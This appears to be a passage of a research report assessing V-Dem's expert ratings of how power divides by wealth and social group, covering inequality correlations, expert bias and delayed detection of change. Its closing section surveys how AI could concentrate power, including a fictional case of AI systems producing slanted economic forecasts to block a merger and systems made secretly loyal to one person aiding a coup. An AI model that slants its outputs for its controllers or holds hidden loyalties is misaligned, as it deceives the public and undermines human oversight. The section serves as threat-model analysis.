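A ten-point difference in the Gini coefficient is large, about one standard deviation in these data. If a standard deviation of the wealth indicator is 1.45 points, as in Sigman and Lindberg's data, a Gini coefficient ten points higher is associated with a wealth indicator score 0.33 points lower by the first method and 0.67 points lower by the second.

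Income inequality adds little to what the other characteristics explain about the wealth indicator, although Cole calls the relationship between inequality and the indicator "quite strong". The other characteristics account for 39.2% of the variation in the indicator, and adding the Gini coefficient raises this to 42.5%. Workers' rights matter more. Countries that fully protect them score 0.42 standard deviations higher than countries that severely restrict them, about the same gap as for an 18-point difference in the Gini coefficient.

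The relationship also varies widely between richer and poorer countries. Among the richest quarter of countries, a Gini index ten points higher is associated with a wealth score about 1.0 standard deviation lower. The difference is about 0.27 standard deviations in the poorest quarter and 0.11 in the middle half, where it is not statistically significant. The Nordic countries probably account for much of the result in the richest quarter, since they have both low inequality and the highest wealth scores.

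Some of the income data are clearly wrong. They give Indonesia a Gini coefficient of 75.3 in 2000 and Mauritius one of 15.4 in 2002, while most other estimates for both countries are around 30 to 40. Random errors like these make a relationship look weaker than it is, so the true link could be stronger than the ordinary regression estimate.

### Does inequality cause the low scores?

Rich people may use their money to gain political power, but people with political power may also write tax laws that make them richer. Cole used instrumental variables to separate these two effects. An instrument is a variable that affects income inequality but has no other connection with the wealth indicator. His instruments were the share of the population under 15, the share aged 65 or over, and infant mortality.

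Infant mortality is a doubtful choice because it may result directly from unequal political power. A government that ignores poor people is less likely to build clinics for them. Sigman and Lindberg's correlation of −0.52 between infant mortality and equal access to power fits this explanation. Age structure has a similar problem, because pensioners vote in large numbers and can make a government attend to people on modest incomes.

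Cole found that the three instruments predict income inequality well, and found no significant evidence that they give conflicting estimates (p = 0.19). But all three are closely related to economic development. If development affects political equality in a way the regression doesn't account for, all three could give estimates that are biased in the same direction and still agree.

A further test found no significant difference between the two methods' estimates (p = 0.14), so Cole prefers the ordinary regression estimate, which is smaller and more precise. This test also assumes that the instruments are valid. The study therefore shows that higher income inequality is associated with lower wealth scores, but provides only weak evidence that one causes the other.

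The direction of cause matters less for judging the indicator, because a good measure of rich people's power should be related to income inequality whether money buys power or power brings money. A bigger difficulty is that some theories predict that the rich will have less power where incomes are more unequal. On one view, inequality angers poor people, who vote and protest, and the rich then give up some power to avoid a revolution. A study that Cole cites found that in nineteenth-century Cundinamarca, a region of Colombia, political office was least concentrated in the municipalities where land ownership was most unequal.

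Other studies have found mixed results. Houle (2018), in *Does economic inequality breed political inequality?*, found that economic inequality tended to go with greater political inequality in both democracies and autocracies. The study used three measures of economic inequality and data on more than 140 countries from 1961 to 2008. Ansell and Samuels (2018) studied over 100 countries since 1960 and found no relationship between inequality and the quality of democracy. This held for income, land and wealth inequality, and for three measures of democracy, including V-Dem's.

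The findings are compatible if inequality changes who has influence within a political system without changing the system itself. A less favorable explanation is that experts consider income inequality when they answer the wealth question but not when they answer questions about elections.

### Sweden first, Burundi tenth, the United States 59th

Cole also ranked the countries by their average score over the years in the data. A score of zero is the sample average, and one unit is one standard deviation.

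| Rank | Country | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sweden | 1.91 |
| 2 | Norway | 1.78 |
| 3 | Netherlands | 1.74 |
| 8 | Niger | 1.54 |
| 10 | Burundi | 1.48 |
| 11 | Argentina | 1.23 |
| 12 | Canada | 1.18 |
| 59 | United States | 0.12 |
| 129 | Ukraine | −1.62 |
| 135 | Honduras | −2.14 |
| 136 | Egypt | −2.16 |

Most of these ratings are what a political scientist would expect. The Nordic countries have strong unions and generous welfare states. In Ukraine, a few very rich businessmen owned the main television channels and financed parties. In Honduras, a few wealthy families have long dominated politics.

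Niger and Burundi are harder to explain. Both are among the poorest countries in the world, and both had military coups during the period. In Burundi, an army dominated by the Tutsi minority controlled politics for most of that time. A high rating could still be right on a literal reading of the wealth question if power came from rank or ethnicity rather than money.

The high scores could also come from lenient experts. Few people know both Burundi and Canada well enough to link the two panels' standards. Burundi's higher rank is therefore weak evidence about which country divides power more equally between rich and poor.

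The American result is easier to trust because the United States ranked 27th out of 133 countries for equality of civil liberties between rich and poor. Experts evidently distinguished between how the state treats poor people and how much influence poor people have over it.

### Are experts rating income inequality?

V-Dem tells experts to rate how far wealth turns into power, not how unequal wealth is. But income inequality is reported every year and influence over policy is hard to see, so an expert who reads that the richest 1% have doubled their share of income might reasonably suspect that they have gained influence, and lower the rating without any political evidence. If many experts did this, the wealth indicator would correlate with the Gini coefficient even if money had no effect on politics. Cole's regression can't show whether the correlation comes from experts rating this way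 or from a real effect.

*Are Increasing Inequalities Threatening Democracy in Europe?* (Lindberg 2019) blurs the distinction. It calls the wealth indicator "socioeconomic equality" and treats its decline as part of a general rise in inequality. Staffan Lindberg was V-Dem's director at the time, so some experts may also think of the score this way when they choose a rating.

Lindberg also provides more direct evidence. For 34 European countries, he compared changes between 1993 and 2017 in several V-Dem scores.

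| Change in the wealth indicator compared with change in | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Equality of health | 0.50 | 0.002 |
| Equality of education | 0.38 | 0.025 |
| Liberal democracy index | 0.13 | 0.452 |

The last row is encouraging because the wealth indicator hardly follows the general state of democracy, at least in Europe. The main concern about the social group indicator was that it did. The other two rows have more than one possible explanation. Poor people who lose influence may then lose good schools and hospitals, or experts may see worse schools and hospitals and conclude that poor people have lost influence. The same survey asks about all three subjects, so one pessimistic expert could also lower all three scores.

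Some countries' scores show that experts do not simply rate material inequality. In Venezuela, the wealth indicator rose by 0.74 between 2007 and 2017, while equality of health fell by 2.03, the largest fall in the world. Experts apparently judged that the old business elite had lost power to the government while poor people lost their medical care. In Britain, income inequality rose steeply in the 1980s and has stayed high since, but the wealth indicator recovered in the 1990s.

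Experts probably use income inequality as one clue among several. An experiment could measure how much weight they give it. V-Dem could write two versions of an anchoring vignette about an invented country, with the same political events in both but a Gini coefficient of 25 in one and 50 in the other. Each version would go to half of the experts, and any difference between the two groups' ratings would come from the income figure.

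### Whose preferences governments follow

Some political scientists study the power of the rich using surveys on proposed policies instead of expert ratings. They work out what people at different incomes wanted and check what the government did. This is close to what experts judge when they answer the wealth question.

In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page used 1,779 survey questions on US policy from 1981 to 2002 to compare the preferences of people in the middle of the income distribution with those of people at the 90th percentile, who earn more than 90% of the population. After they accounted for what these richer people and organised interest groups wanted, the average citizen's preferences made almost no difference to whether a policy passed.

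V-Dem's experts reached a similar view. V-Dem's yearly democracy report (2018) names the United States, along with Albania, Chile, Costa Rica and Uruguay, as liberal democracies with unusually low scores on the wealth indicator. According to the report, poorer citizens in these countries have real influence only over issues that matter little to the wealthy, which is answer 2.

However, critics of Gilens and Page think they exaggerate the power of the rich. *When Do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) found that majorities of middle-income and rich Americans agreed on about nine in ten of the same policies. When they disagreed, the rich won only slightly more often than the middle. That would be closer to answer 3, under which people of average income have almost as much influence as the wealthy. Careful experts who follow this debate could therefore choose answers one category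 apart.

Newer studies have looked at countries with much higher wealth scores. Schakel (2021) on the Netherlands, Mathisen (2023) on Norway, and Elsässer, Hense and Schäfer (2021) on Germany all found that policy follows the preferences of better-off citizens more closely than those of poorer ones. These findings are compatible with the high places of Norway and the Netherlands in Cole's ranking, because V-Dem's experts don't consider power there completely equal either. According to *State of the world 2017* (Lührmann, Mechkova and colleagues, 2018), only 0.2% of the world's population lived in countries where power was distributed equally between economic groups. That is about 15 million people, which is less than the population of the Netherlands, so the Netherlands was not one of those countries.

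No published study seems to have tested the wealth indicator against measures of whose preferences governments follow. One obstacle is that most of these measures come from single-country studies, which use different survey questions and periods. However, a 2013 study by Rosset, Giger and Bernauer, which Cole summarises, covers 24 democracies. It found that as income inequality increases, governments represent middle and especially high earners best. A researcher could compare the gap in representation between income groups in each country with that country's wealth score. With 24 countries, though, the correlation would need to be about 0.4 or stronger to be statistically significant.

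Even a strong correlation would leave much unchecked. Researchers can do such studies only where people answer surveys freely, so they can't use them to check Burundi's score. Ordinary surveys include almost no billionaires. Someone at the 90th percentile is more likely to be a dentist or an engineer than a newspaper owner, and may have little more influence over a minister than anyone else. Survey questions also cover only policies that somebody has proposed, so the studies miss cases where the rich keep an idea off the agenda.

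### Gains and losses from 2007 to 2017

Michael Coppedge, one of V-Dem's founders, says in Science News' *Is U.S. democracy in decline?* that V-Dem's data are "very good for tracking changes within countries over time". Comparing a country with its own past avoids much of the difficulty with Burundi and Canada, because many of the same experts rate both dates.

V-Dem listed every country whose wealth score, on the 0-to-4 version of the scale, changed significantly between 2007 and 2017. Fourteen scores fell and six rose. Lührmann and colleagues explain that a change counts as significant only if the 68% credible intervals for the two years don't overlap.

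| Region | Falls | Rises |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | Burundi (−1.84), Mauritania (−1.47), Mali (−0.63) | Somalia (+0.81) |
| Middle East and North Africa | Iraq (−1.46), Yemen (−1.10), Iran (−0.82) | Tunisia (+0.98), Egypt (+0.95) |
| Asia and the Pacific | India (−0.85), Fiji (−0.82), Myanmar (−0.71), Bangladesh (−0.61), Vanuatu (−0.60), Pakistan (−0.58) | None |
| Latin America | Panama (−1.02) | Venezuela (+0.74), Ecuador (+0.69) |
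| Europe and Central Asia | Turkmenistan (−0.43) | Greece (+0.57) |

Several of the rises make sense. Before 2011, relatives of Tunisia's president controlled a large part of the economy, and wealthy businessmen sat in Egypt's cabinet. Uprisings removed both governments in 2011. Egypt's score was higher in 2017 than in 2007, even though the army had taken power by then. This suggests the experts were judging the influence of wealthy people and not just how free the country was.

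Greece's wealth score rose during the debt crisis, while its social group score fell significantly after 2012. V-Dem connects the fall to the success of nationalist parties hostile to immigrants and minorities. If experts had simply become more pessimistic about Greek politics, both scores should have fallen.

The fall in Burundi's rating is harder to interpret. Former rebels won the 2005 election, and some of the new ruling party's officials became rich in office. Experts may have come to see them as a wealthy class with a hold on power. But experts may also have lowered their ratings because the government violently suppressed protests in 2015. Changes in the panel of experts could explain part of the fall too.

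Lührmann and colleagues report that the wealthy gained significantly more power in countries with 1.9 billion people, a quarter of the world's population. About 1.3 billion of them lived in India, so roughly two thirds of the total depends on how a handful of experts rated one country. The average wealth score has fallen steeply since 1972 if countries are weighted by population, but has hardly changed if every country counts equally.

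### Russia and its neighbours

Russia in the 1990s is one of the clearest modern cases of wealthy people gaining political power. A small group of businessmen, the oligarchs, bought much of the country's oil and metal industry from the state at low prices. Miller (2024), in *Why Russia's Democracy Broke*, describes how they funded the political parties, and how the government ended their independent power in the early 2000s.

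The wealth score should therefore have fallen sharply in the 1990s. The expected change after that is less clear. If the oligarchs lost power to officials, the score should have risen. But many senior officials became very rich, and an expert who counted them as wealthy would have kept the rating low.

V-Dem's 2018 report doesn't give Russia's yearly scores or their credible intervals. It attributes much of the fall in the population-weighted world average to Eastern Europe and Central Asia, which fits the direction expected for Russia in the 1990s. Russia had by far the largest population in the region, so its score probably contributed a lot to the fall. The report's list of significant changes starts in 2007, after the oligarchs had gained and then lost their independent power, so it can't show whether Russia's score changed at the right time.

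The fall of communism also changed who counts as wealthy. If a Soviet factory director bought the factory in 1993 and kept the same influence, the rating should fall, because that influence now belongs to a rich owner rather than an official. Part of the decline in post-communist countries may therefore reflect officials turning their positions into property.

Belarus and Ukraine are a clearer comparison. Ukraine's oligarchs kept their parties and television channels, while the government of Belarus kept most large companies in state hands and did not let a similar group develop. V-Dem's wealth score for Ukraine in 2017 was low even among electoral autocracies (countries whose elections are not free or fair enough to count as democratic), while Belarus scored as high as many liberal democracies.

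These scores are sensible as ratings of whether money brings power, but they would make no sense as ratings of democracy, because Ukrainians could choose between real opponents at elections and Belarusians could not. Someone who takes a high score to mean that ordinary people have influence could be badly misled.

### Britain and the United States

In Britain, the score followed politics quite closely. Lindberg reports that it improved more than any other country's in Europe between 1993 and 2017, as it recovered in the 1990s from a low point under Margaret Thatcher, which he attributes to economic austerity. Another possible reason for the low point is that her governments greatly weakened the trade unions, which had given workers a direct say in national policy.

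Over the same period, the European average fell from a high of about 3.25 to nearly 2.5. Some of the largest falls were in Albania, the Czech Republic, Norway, Romania, Slovenia and Spain. Norway's large fall is surprising because it still had one of the highest scores in 2017, so it must have started near the top of the scale.

In the United States, the rich gained over a longer period and without a single turning point. In *Democrats keep saying America is an "oligarchy." Is that true?*, Drutman (2025) considers the country distinctly oligarchic by the beginning of this century, citing economic inequality and money in politics. Between 1975 and 2018, the income needed to be in the top 1% of earners rose from $257,000 to $761,100 after inflation, while the typical full-time worker's pay rose from $42,000 to $50,000.

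Published summaries of the wealth indicator describe a decline but differ on when it happened. V-Dem writes that the population-weighted average for Western Europe and North America has declined since 1972, reflecting less equal access to power in large countries such as the United States. But the American score didn't change significantly between 2007 and 2017. The report gives no yearly American scores or intervals, so it can't show whether the score began to fall before, during or after the rise in income inequality.

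Cole's estimates give a rough idea of how large a fall in the wealth indicator to expect. The American Gini coefficient, after taxes and benefits, rose by about six points between 1980 and 2010. For a rise of that size, the average estimate for all countries implies a fall of 0.14 standard deviations, or about 0.2 points, while the much larger estimate for rich countries implies about 0.9 points, or 0.3 per decade. Declines this gradual could easily fail V-Dem's test of significance over ten years, even if they were real and continued for a generation.

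More recent evidence comes from broader measures. International IDEA's *Beyond polarized narratives* (2024) ranks the United States 57th in the world for economic equality, level with Georgia and Tunisia, and reports a decline since 2021. International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation, takes much of its data from V-Dem, so this is not an independent check. Bump's *Visualizing the erosion of American democracy* charts a fall in V-Dem's measure of egalitarianism that was especially visible in the latest year. That measure combines many indicators, so its fall doesn't show that the wealth indicator also fell.

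Even a yearly series that moved at the right time would not prove that the indicator can give a warning, because V-Dem's experts rated 1980s Britain and 1990s Russia long afterwards, when they already knew who had gained power. A fairer test would use changes since 2012, when worldwide data collection began, and compare the scores V-Dem published at the time with its later scores for the same years.

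## Whether experts are biased or notice change late

Experts who rate the current year don't know how events will turn out, and they can go wrong in two ways. Shared pessimism might lead them to lower their ratings when nothing has changed, which would be a false alarm. They might also repeat last year's rating while power gradually shifts, and change it only after a dramatic event, which would be a late alarm. Most of the research is about false alarms, and nearly all of it is about democracy in general.

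### Errors that all experts share

V-Dem's model can correct for one expert who is always stricter than the others, because that expert's ratings differ from theirs. But if all five experts on a country become stricter after 2015 and lower their ratings from 3 to 2, the ratings are the same as if the country had become less equal, so the model can't correct for the change. Recruiting more experts doesn't help if the new ones have also become stricter.

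The political scientists Little and Meng, in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), describe the problem with a simple sum:

change in average score = real change + change in shared bias

If experts are always too pessimistic by 0.2 points, the error cancels out when we compare two years. But if they become 0.2 points more pessimistic between those years, the average score falls by 0.2 even though the country has not changed. In *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* (2024), a reply to Little and Meng, Knutsen, Marquardt and eight other V-Dem researchers concede that V-Dem's model probably could not adjust if all the experts on a country became stricter at the same time.

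Correcting such an error requires a measure that changing standards don't affect. Little and Meng cite a 2014 study of human rights by Christopher Fariss, who argued that monitors had become better at finding abuses, which made raters who relied on their reports harsher. His model corrected for this using some measures that he considered unaffected by the change.

V-Dem's anchoring vignettes, which describe invented countries, could also help test whether experts' standards have changed. The descriptions stay the same, so if the same experts rated the same vignette lower in 2026 than in 2017, their standards must have become stricter. This test would not detect experts who kept the same standards but rated real countries lower because they saw more bad news about them.

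### Little and Meng's countable indicators

Average democracy scores from V-Dem and Freedom House fell modestly in the decade to 2021. Little and Meng checked this decline against facts that any well-informed person should agree on, such as whether the governing party lost an election. Most of their data start in 1980 and end around 2020.

| What Little and Meng counted | Trend |
|---|---|
| How often governing parties lose elections | More often until about 2000, then no clear trend |
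| Winners' share of votes or seats | Falling slightly |
| Index of whether several parties can compete (0 to 1) | Rose from about 0.7 to 0.95 in the 1990s, then stable |
| Countries where the executive controls every lawmaking chamber | Over 70% before the 1990s, about 55% around 2010 |
| Leaders who tried to evade a term limit, 2000–2018 | 60 of 234, of whom 34 succeeded; no clear trend |
| Journalists jailed | Rising since about 2000 |
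| Journalists murdered | Falling since about 2008 |

They also averaged twelve indicators into one index, which has stayed roughly flat or risen slightly since 2000. When they weighted countries by population, the index began falling around 2018, though largely because of India and China.

Little and Meng's main argument is that if more leaders were taking over television channels and election commissions to stay in power, governing parties should be winning elections more often and by larger margins. They found no sign of this. They accept that democracy declined in some countries, such as Hungary and Venezuela, but conclude that the evidence for a major worldwide decline is weak, and that bias among experts probably explains at least some of the gap between the two kinds of data.

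They suggest several reasons why bias might have grown. Mobile phones and social media expose abuses that would once have stayed hidden. Journalists and academics write far more about democratic decline than they used to, which may have raised experts' standards. Experts who live in the United States may also have projected worries about their own country onto others. Writing for Freedom House, Gorokhovskaia (2024) objects in *Difficult to Count, Important to Measure* that this last point does not apply to most of its analysts. It doesn't apply to most of V-Dem's either, since people who have lived in the country they rate supply 96.5% of the ratings, according to V-Dem (2025). But experts elsewhere can read the same international news as those in the United States, so that news could still influence their ratings.

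Little and Meng acknowledge a weak point in the argument about elections. Governing parties might be cheating more but also governing worse, so that the two effects on their vote cancel out. Little and Meng know of no evidence for this before 2020, but events outside a government's control can clearly reduce its vote too. In 2024, after a surge in inflation, governing parties lost votes in almost every rich democracy that held a national election.

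Election results also provide very little evidence about how power is divided between rich and poor. If two parties depend on the same donors and take turns in office, governing parties lose regularly, so the country does well on Little and Meng's index, but the right answer to the wealth question may still be 1. Their findings therefore can't show that a falling wealth score is mistaken.

### V-Dem's reply

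Knutsen and colleagues include several of V-Dem's founders, so they have a stake in the outcome. They first argue that most of the index's indicators are so easy to meet that a country can lose much of its democracy before its score falls. China received a perfect score every year from 1982 to 2017, including the year of the Tiananmen Square massacre, because only four of the twelve indicators had data for China and it met all four. Turkey's highest score was for 1980, the year of a military coup.

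Little and Meng reply in *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding* (2024) that they never meant the index to assess single countries. This is a fair defence against the example of China, since a score that is always too high doesn't distort a trend. But it doesn't address the problem that some kinds of decline may not affect the indicators. If today's leaders mostly weaken courts and intimidate journalists, an index made mainly from election results and constitutional rules will miss much of the decline.

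The index also has missing data. At least a quarter of the indicators are missing from 43% of its yearly country scores, and the gaps are more common where V-Dem's electoral index was falling. Knutsen and colleagues conclude that the index is biased against finding decline. This is plausible, but it relies on V-Dem's scores to identify the declining countries, and those scores are themselves in dispute.

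They also point out that counting involves judgment. In the election dataset that Little and Meng used, two coders agreed on 58% to 98% of cases, depending on the question, and on 83% on average. Still, deciding who won an election takes less judgment than deciding whether the wealthy have a "dominant hold" on power.

Knutsen and colleagues then looked for signs of shared pessimism in V-Dem's data.

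**Uneven change.** If experts had become more pessimistic in general, scores should have fallen nearly everywhere. Between 2012 and 2022, V-Dem's electoral index fell significantly in 32 countries, rose significantly in 11 and didn't change significantly in more than 100. Indicators of censorship and the repression of civil society fell most often, and indicators of elections least often. This is good evidence that general pessimism did not cause the steep falls. It is weaker evidence against a small drop in every country, because the credible intervals are so wide that a drop of 0.03 would not be significant in any country, though it would still lower the world average by 0.03.

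Knutsen and colleagues expected a common bias to make countries' scores move more alike from year to year, but they found that yearly changes have become more varied. However, a bias that lowers every score by the same amount affects only the average change, not how much the changes vary. The average yearly change was tiny, though tiny changes in the same direction add up over a decade.

**Revisions of old ratings.** At each update, experts see their earlier ratings and can change them. Experts who had become more pessimistic might lower some. Between the 2019 and 2023 releases, fewer than 1.4% of experts changed any earlier ratings for any given indicator, and the changes went in both directions. However, V-Dem allows experts to revise a rating only if they have found better information, so those who had only become more pessimistic were supposed to leave their old ratings alone. Revising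 also takes time and means admitting a mistake.

Knutsen and colleagues cite a 2022 study of whether experts' political sympathies affected V-Dem's corruption ratings. Experts who supported the free market were no more likely than others to rate market economies as clean, and those strongly committed to liberal democracy did not favour liberal countries.

They also compared how much experts disagree on two questions about elections. Disagreement about whether any party boycotted an election, a fairly factual question, didn't depend on the type of country or period. On the broad question of whether an election was free and fair, experts disagreed more about recent years and less democratic countries. This suggests that broad questions are more vulnerable to bias, although disagreement is not the same as bias. The wealth and social group questions are both broad.

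Little and Meng also cite a test by the political scientist Nils Weidmann, who found no evidence that experts who gave their ratings after particular events were more pessimistic. They welcome all these tests but say that none directly examines a bias that all experts share and that grows over time. They are right, though such a bias is so hard to observe that indirect tests may be the best available.

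In V-Dem's documents, Coppedge and colleagues refer readers to a 2024 paper by Tetteh and Edgell for a detailed analysis of whether experts' errors vary over time. But the paper listed under those names in their bibliography is about education and mass mobilisation in autocracies, so the reference is probably a mistake.

### An experiment with 334 experts

In 2024, Marquardt and colleagues tested whether thinking about the state of democracy in the world makes experts more pessimistic about their own country. They invited everyone rating countries for V-Dem that year to take a short extra survey, and 334 experts, roughly a fifth of those invited, completed it.

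Of these experts, 88% thought that democracy had declined worldwide over the past decade, and 68% expected it to decline over the next. Experts who saw a steeper decline worldwide also tended to see a steeper decline in their own country. Pessimism about the world could affect how they judge their own country, or they could be generalising from the country they know best.

To separate the two, Marquardt and colleagues randomly varied the order of the questions. About half of the experts answered the question about world democracy first, which should have brought to mind any gloom they felt about the world. The others first answered the questions about their own country, including one on whether its restaurants had improved. The answers run from 0 for a substantial decline to 1 for a substantial improvement.

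| Trend in the expert's own country | Own country first | World first | Difference | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy | 0.35 | 0.31 | −0.04 | −0.11 to +0.02 |
| Restaurant quality | 0.71 | 0.63 | −0.08 | −0.14 to −0.02 |

The effect on democracy was not statistically significant. Even the largest effect in the 95% range is less than half the 0.25 gap between neighbouring answers on this scale.

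The result for restaurants is harder to explain. Marquardt and colleagues take it as a sign that general gloom affects experts' opinions on other subjects but not on the subject they know. If they are right, whether gloom affects answers to the wealth question depends on which kind of subject it resembles more. The experts who answer it have studied political equality, but they rarely have good evidence of what rich people obtained from a minister in private, and mood may have more influence when there is little evidence.

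The experiment was also a mild test, since an expert who has read about democratic decline for ten years probably doesn't become much more pessimistic after being asked about it once. Marquardt and colleagues themselves call for stronger tests.

They then compared the survey answers with how the same experts had changed their V-Dem ratings between 2012 and 2023. Among experts on the same country, those who saw a steeper decline in the world had lowered their ratings more. The link was stronger for experts' views of their own country.

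| V-Dem ratings compared | Link with view of own country | Link with view of the world |
|---|---|---|
| All indicators with ordered answers | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Indicators in the liberal democracy index | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Eight vague or complex indicators | 0.16 | 0.12 |

Each figure is the predicted difference in rating change, as a share of the full scale, between an expert who saw a substantial improvement and one who saw a substantial decline. The figure of 0.05 therefore equals 0.2 points on a question scored from 0 to 4. Marquardt and colleagues conclude that pessimism about the world plays "a minor role at most".

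The link is small compared with the full scale, but so is the decline it might explain. On average, the experts placed the trend in world democracy at 0.18, which is 0.32 below the neutral answer of 0.5. Multiplying that gap by 0.09 gives 0.03, which matches the average decline in the same experts' ratings on the liberal democracy indicators. If the link arose entirely because gloom about the world affected the ratings, that gloom could account for the entire average decline.

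Bias probably accounts for much less of the small fall in the average, because the experiment found little effect and because experts who notice a decline in their own country may conclude that the world is declining too. But the study doesn't rule out that bias caused a good part of the fall. It is much more reassuring about large changes in single countries, which a bias of 0.03 can't explain.

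*Measuring Backsliding with Observables* (Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues, 2024) uses observable facts such as election results to predict countries' scores in three well-known democracy indices, including V-Dem's. It finds a worldwide decline that began later and was milder than some of the original indices suggest, which partly supports Little and Meng. Gerring and Pemstein, who co-wrote the paper, also work on V-Dem, so they have no obvious reason to favour this conclusion.

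### The United States in 2025

The American liberal democracy index fell from 0.75 to 0.57 in 2025, a record drop and a current example of the dispute. V-Dem published the figure in March 2026. The experts had given most of the ratings within months of the events, without knowing how the presidency would end.

The argument that these ratings are a false alarm is that this panel is unusually likely to be swayed by a shared mood. Most of its members are probably American academics, few of whom support President Trump, and they see constant news coverage of threats to democracy. Little and Meng, writing before these ratings, warned that concern about the United States could affect experts in this way.

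They also cite Polity, a project that rates political regimes, as having scored the United States wrongly. Polity lowered the country's score from 10 to 8 after the 2016 election, which was lower than its score during racial segregation. By 2020 the score was 5, the same as Somalia's and Haiti's.

In *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion* (2024), Helmke, Rau and colleagues used 19 rounds of a survey by Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists, in which American academics and members of the public rate US democracy. Experts who took part more often, and those who had also rated countries for V-Dem, were not noticeably more pessimistic than other experts. This counts against the idea that the most worried academics volunteer as raters. But the comparison can't reveal a bias that frequent and occasional participants share, and they may well share one if nearly all of them dislike the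 same president.

Much of the fall appears to have been real. Experts lowered their ratings of voting rights less steeply than their ratings of limits on the executive. If they had simply been expressing dislike of the president, they would probably have lowered both equally steeply.

Some countable facts also support a fall in the index, but they can't establish whether it should have fallen by 0.18 or by 0.08. In 2025 Trump signed more than 200 executive orders, more than Joe Biden signed in four years. In one night that year, he also dismissed about 17 inspectors general, the officials who investigate misconduct in government departments.

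Little and Meng's index would not have shown the change. It has data on only seven indicators for the United States, and six of them have had perfect scores every year since 1980. The seventh is whether the governing party lost the last election. Because the Democrats lost in 2024, the United States would receive a perfect score for 2025 under the same rules.

Researchers could test for political bias using V-Dem's file of individual ratings, which shows how much each anonymous expert lowered the American scores. They could compare experts living in the United States with those living abroad, or strong supporters of liberal democracy with the rest. If the ratings fell by about the same amount in every group, partisanship would be a less likely explanation.

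### Evidence of late alarms

Researchers have paid much less attention to whether experts report declines late, although two features of V-Dem's method make this likely when change is gradual. One is that experts can't choose a rating between two answers. Suppose that equality between rich and poor falls by 0.1 points a year, starting midway between two thresholds that are one point apart. An expert who perceives this perfectly lowers the rating after five years. If five experts' thresholds vary as much as V-Dem assumes, with a standard deviation of 0.2, the first typically lowers the rating after nearly three years and the last after about seven.

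In the early years of such a decline, the only sign is therefore one expert who disagrees with the others. A country's score is also unlikely to fall far unless most of its experts lower their ratings. Knutsen and colleagues consider this a protection against bias, but it makes the score slower to show a real decline.

Testing whether a change is statistically significant adds a further delay. Knutsen and colleagues looked at changes over ten-year periods and found that uncertain declines in the electoral index became more common from about 2000. Significant declines did not outnumber significant improvements until 2016 or 2018, more than 15 years after those first signs. This comparison makes the scores look more timely than they would have been, because the experts rated the early 2000s with hindsight.

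Experts don't seem to be late in noticing changes in democracy in general. If they were, scores based on their ratings should start to fall after observable indicators do, but Weitzel and colleagues found that some indices began to fall earlier. Either the experts noticed subtle manipulation before it affected elections, or they were already pessimistic and the real decline followed by coincidence. The first explanation would make expert ratings valuable as a warning, but the timing alone can't show which is right.

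The rarity of revisions also does not show that experts notice change on time, because those who notice it late may not go back and correct their earlier ratings. An expert who realises in 2026 that the rich have been gaining influence since 2020 may enter a lower rating only for 2026. The score would then show a sudden change in the wrong year, and the file of revisions would contain no record of the delay.

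### The risk for the wealth and social group indicators

No published study seems to have tested either indicator separately for an error that experts share and that changes over time. Knutsen and colleagues examined indicators from the electoral and liberal democracy indices, which include neither. Marquardt and colleagues' widest comparison pools every indicator with ordered answers, so it should include both, but they report only one result for the pool.

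For the wealth indicator, the greater risk seems to be that experts notice change late. Elections, arrests and court rulings are dated events that make the news, but a donor's growing influence over tax law usually isn't. An expert with no particular event to point to will probably repeat last year's answer. This may be why the American wealth score didn't change significantly between 2007 and 2017, unless the rich had gained most of their power before then.

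Experts may also report a change that hasn't happened, particularly after a year in which billionaires were constantly in the news. In the United States, Elon Musk spent more than $250 million on the 2024 election and then led an effort to cut the federal government. Experts who lowered the wealth rating for 2025 may have been responding to a real gain in power by the rich or to sudden publicity about power that rich donors already had.

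The social group indicator is probably more likely to show a decline that did not happen, because its scores follow civil liberties so closely that experts' pessimism about a government could lower them too.

Of the experts Marquardt and colleagues surveyed, 56% had worked on V-Dem's political equality questions. A researcher could use the existing data for a first test of whether the experts who were most pessimistic about the world had also lowered their wealth and social group ratings the most.

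## Whether the scores would move if the controllers of AI gained power

Experts are most likely to notice a shift of power late when no coup, election or new law marks it, and AI could concentrate power in several ways without such an event. Whether the scores move also depends on who gains the power, because the two questions cover only divisions by wealth and by social group. The controllers of advanced AI are the owners, executives or officials who decide what the most capable systems do, and they don't always fit either division.

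### How AI could concentrate political power

Governments need people to work, pay taxes and serve in the army and police, which gives people without wealth some influence. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that AI could remove much of this need. Pay for labour has made up about 60% of American economic output for over a century. If companies could replace strikers with AI systems, strikes would lose most of their force. If most tax revenue came from the profits of AI companies, governments would also have less financial reason to keep their citizens educated, healthy and satisfied.

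Kulveit and colleagues compare this future to rentier states, which get most of their revenue from oil or similar sources and depend less on their citizens. The comparison fits Sigman and Lindberg's finding that power was distributed much less equally than resources in several countries of Central Asia and the Middle East.

The comparison has limits. Pensioners can't strike and pay little tax on wages, yet many democracies treat them well because they vote. People who lost their jobs to AI could still vote in a democracy, so they would probably lose influence more slowly there than in a dictatorship.

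Wealth is a second route to power. In *Extreme power concentration*, an article for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Hadshar expects automation to move income from workers to the owners of capital, who could spend it on political influence. At present, wealthy people need many others to cooperate with them. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million. Someone with a large AI workforce could carry out projects on that scale without persuading so many people that the projects were acceptable.

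Governments could also come to depend on a few companies. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, report that Nvidia had 83% of the market for AI chips by value in early 2026, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two thirds of the world's computing capacity for AI. Hadshar describes a fictional future in which AI companies supply most of the US government's tax revenue. The president proposes to block a merger between two of them. AI systems that run on one company's technology then produce economic models that predict collapse, and the proposal is quietly dropped.

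A fourth route is through officials and armed forces. Even dictators need soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse orders or join a coup. Stead and Hobbs suggest that a ruler with loyal AI systems could do without many of them. Hadshar adds that developers might be able to make AI systems secretly loyal to one person, and that a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup because other forces stayed out.

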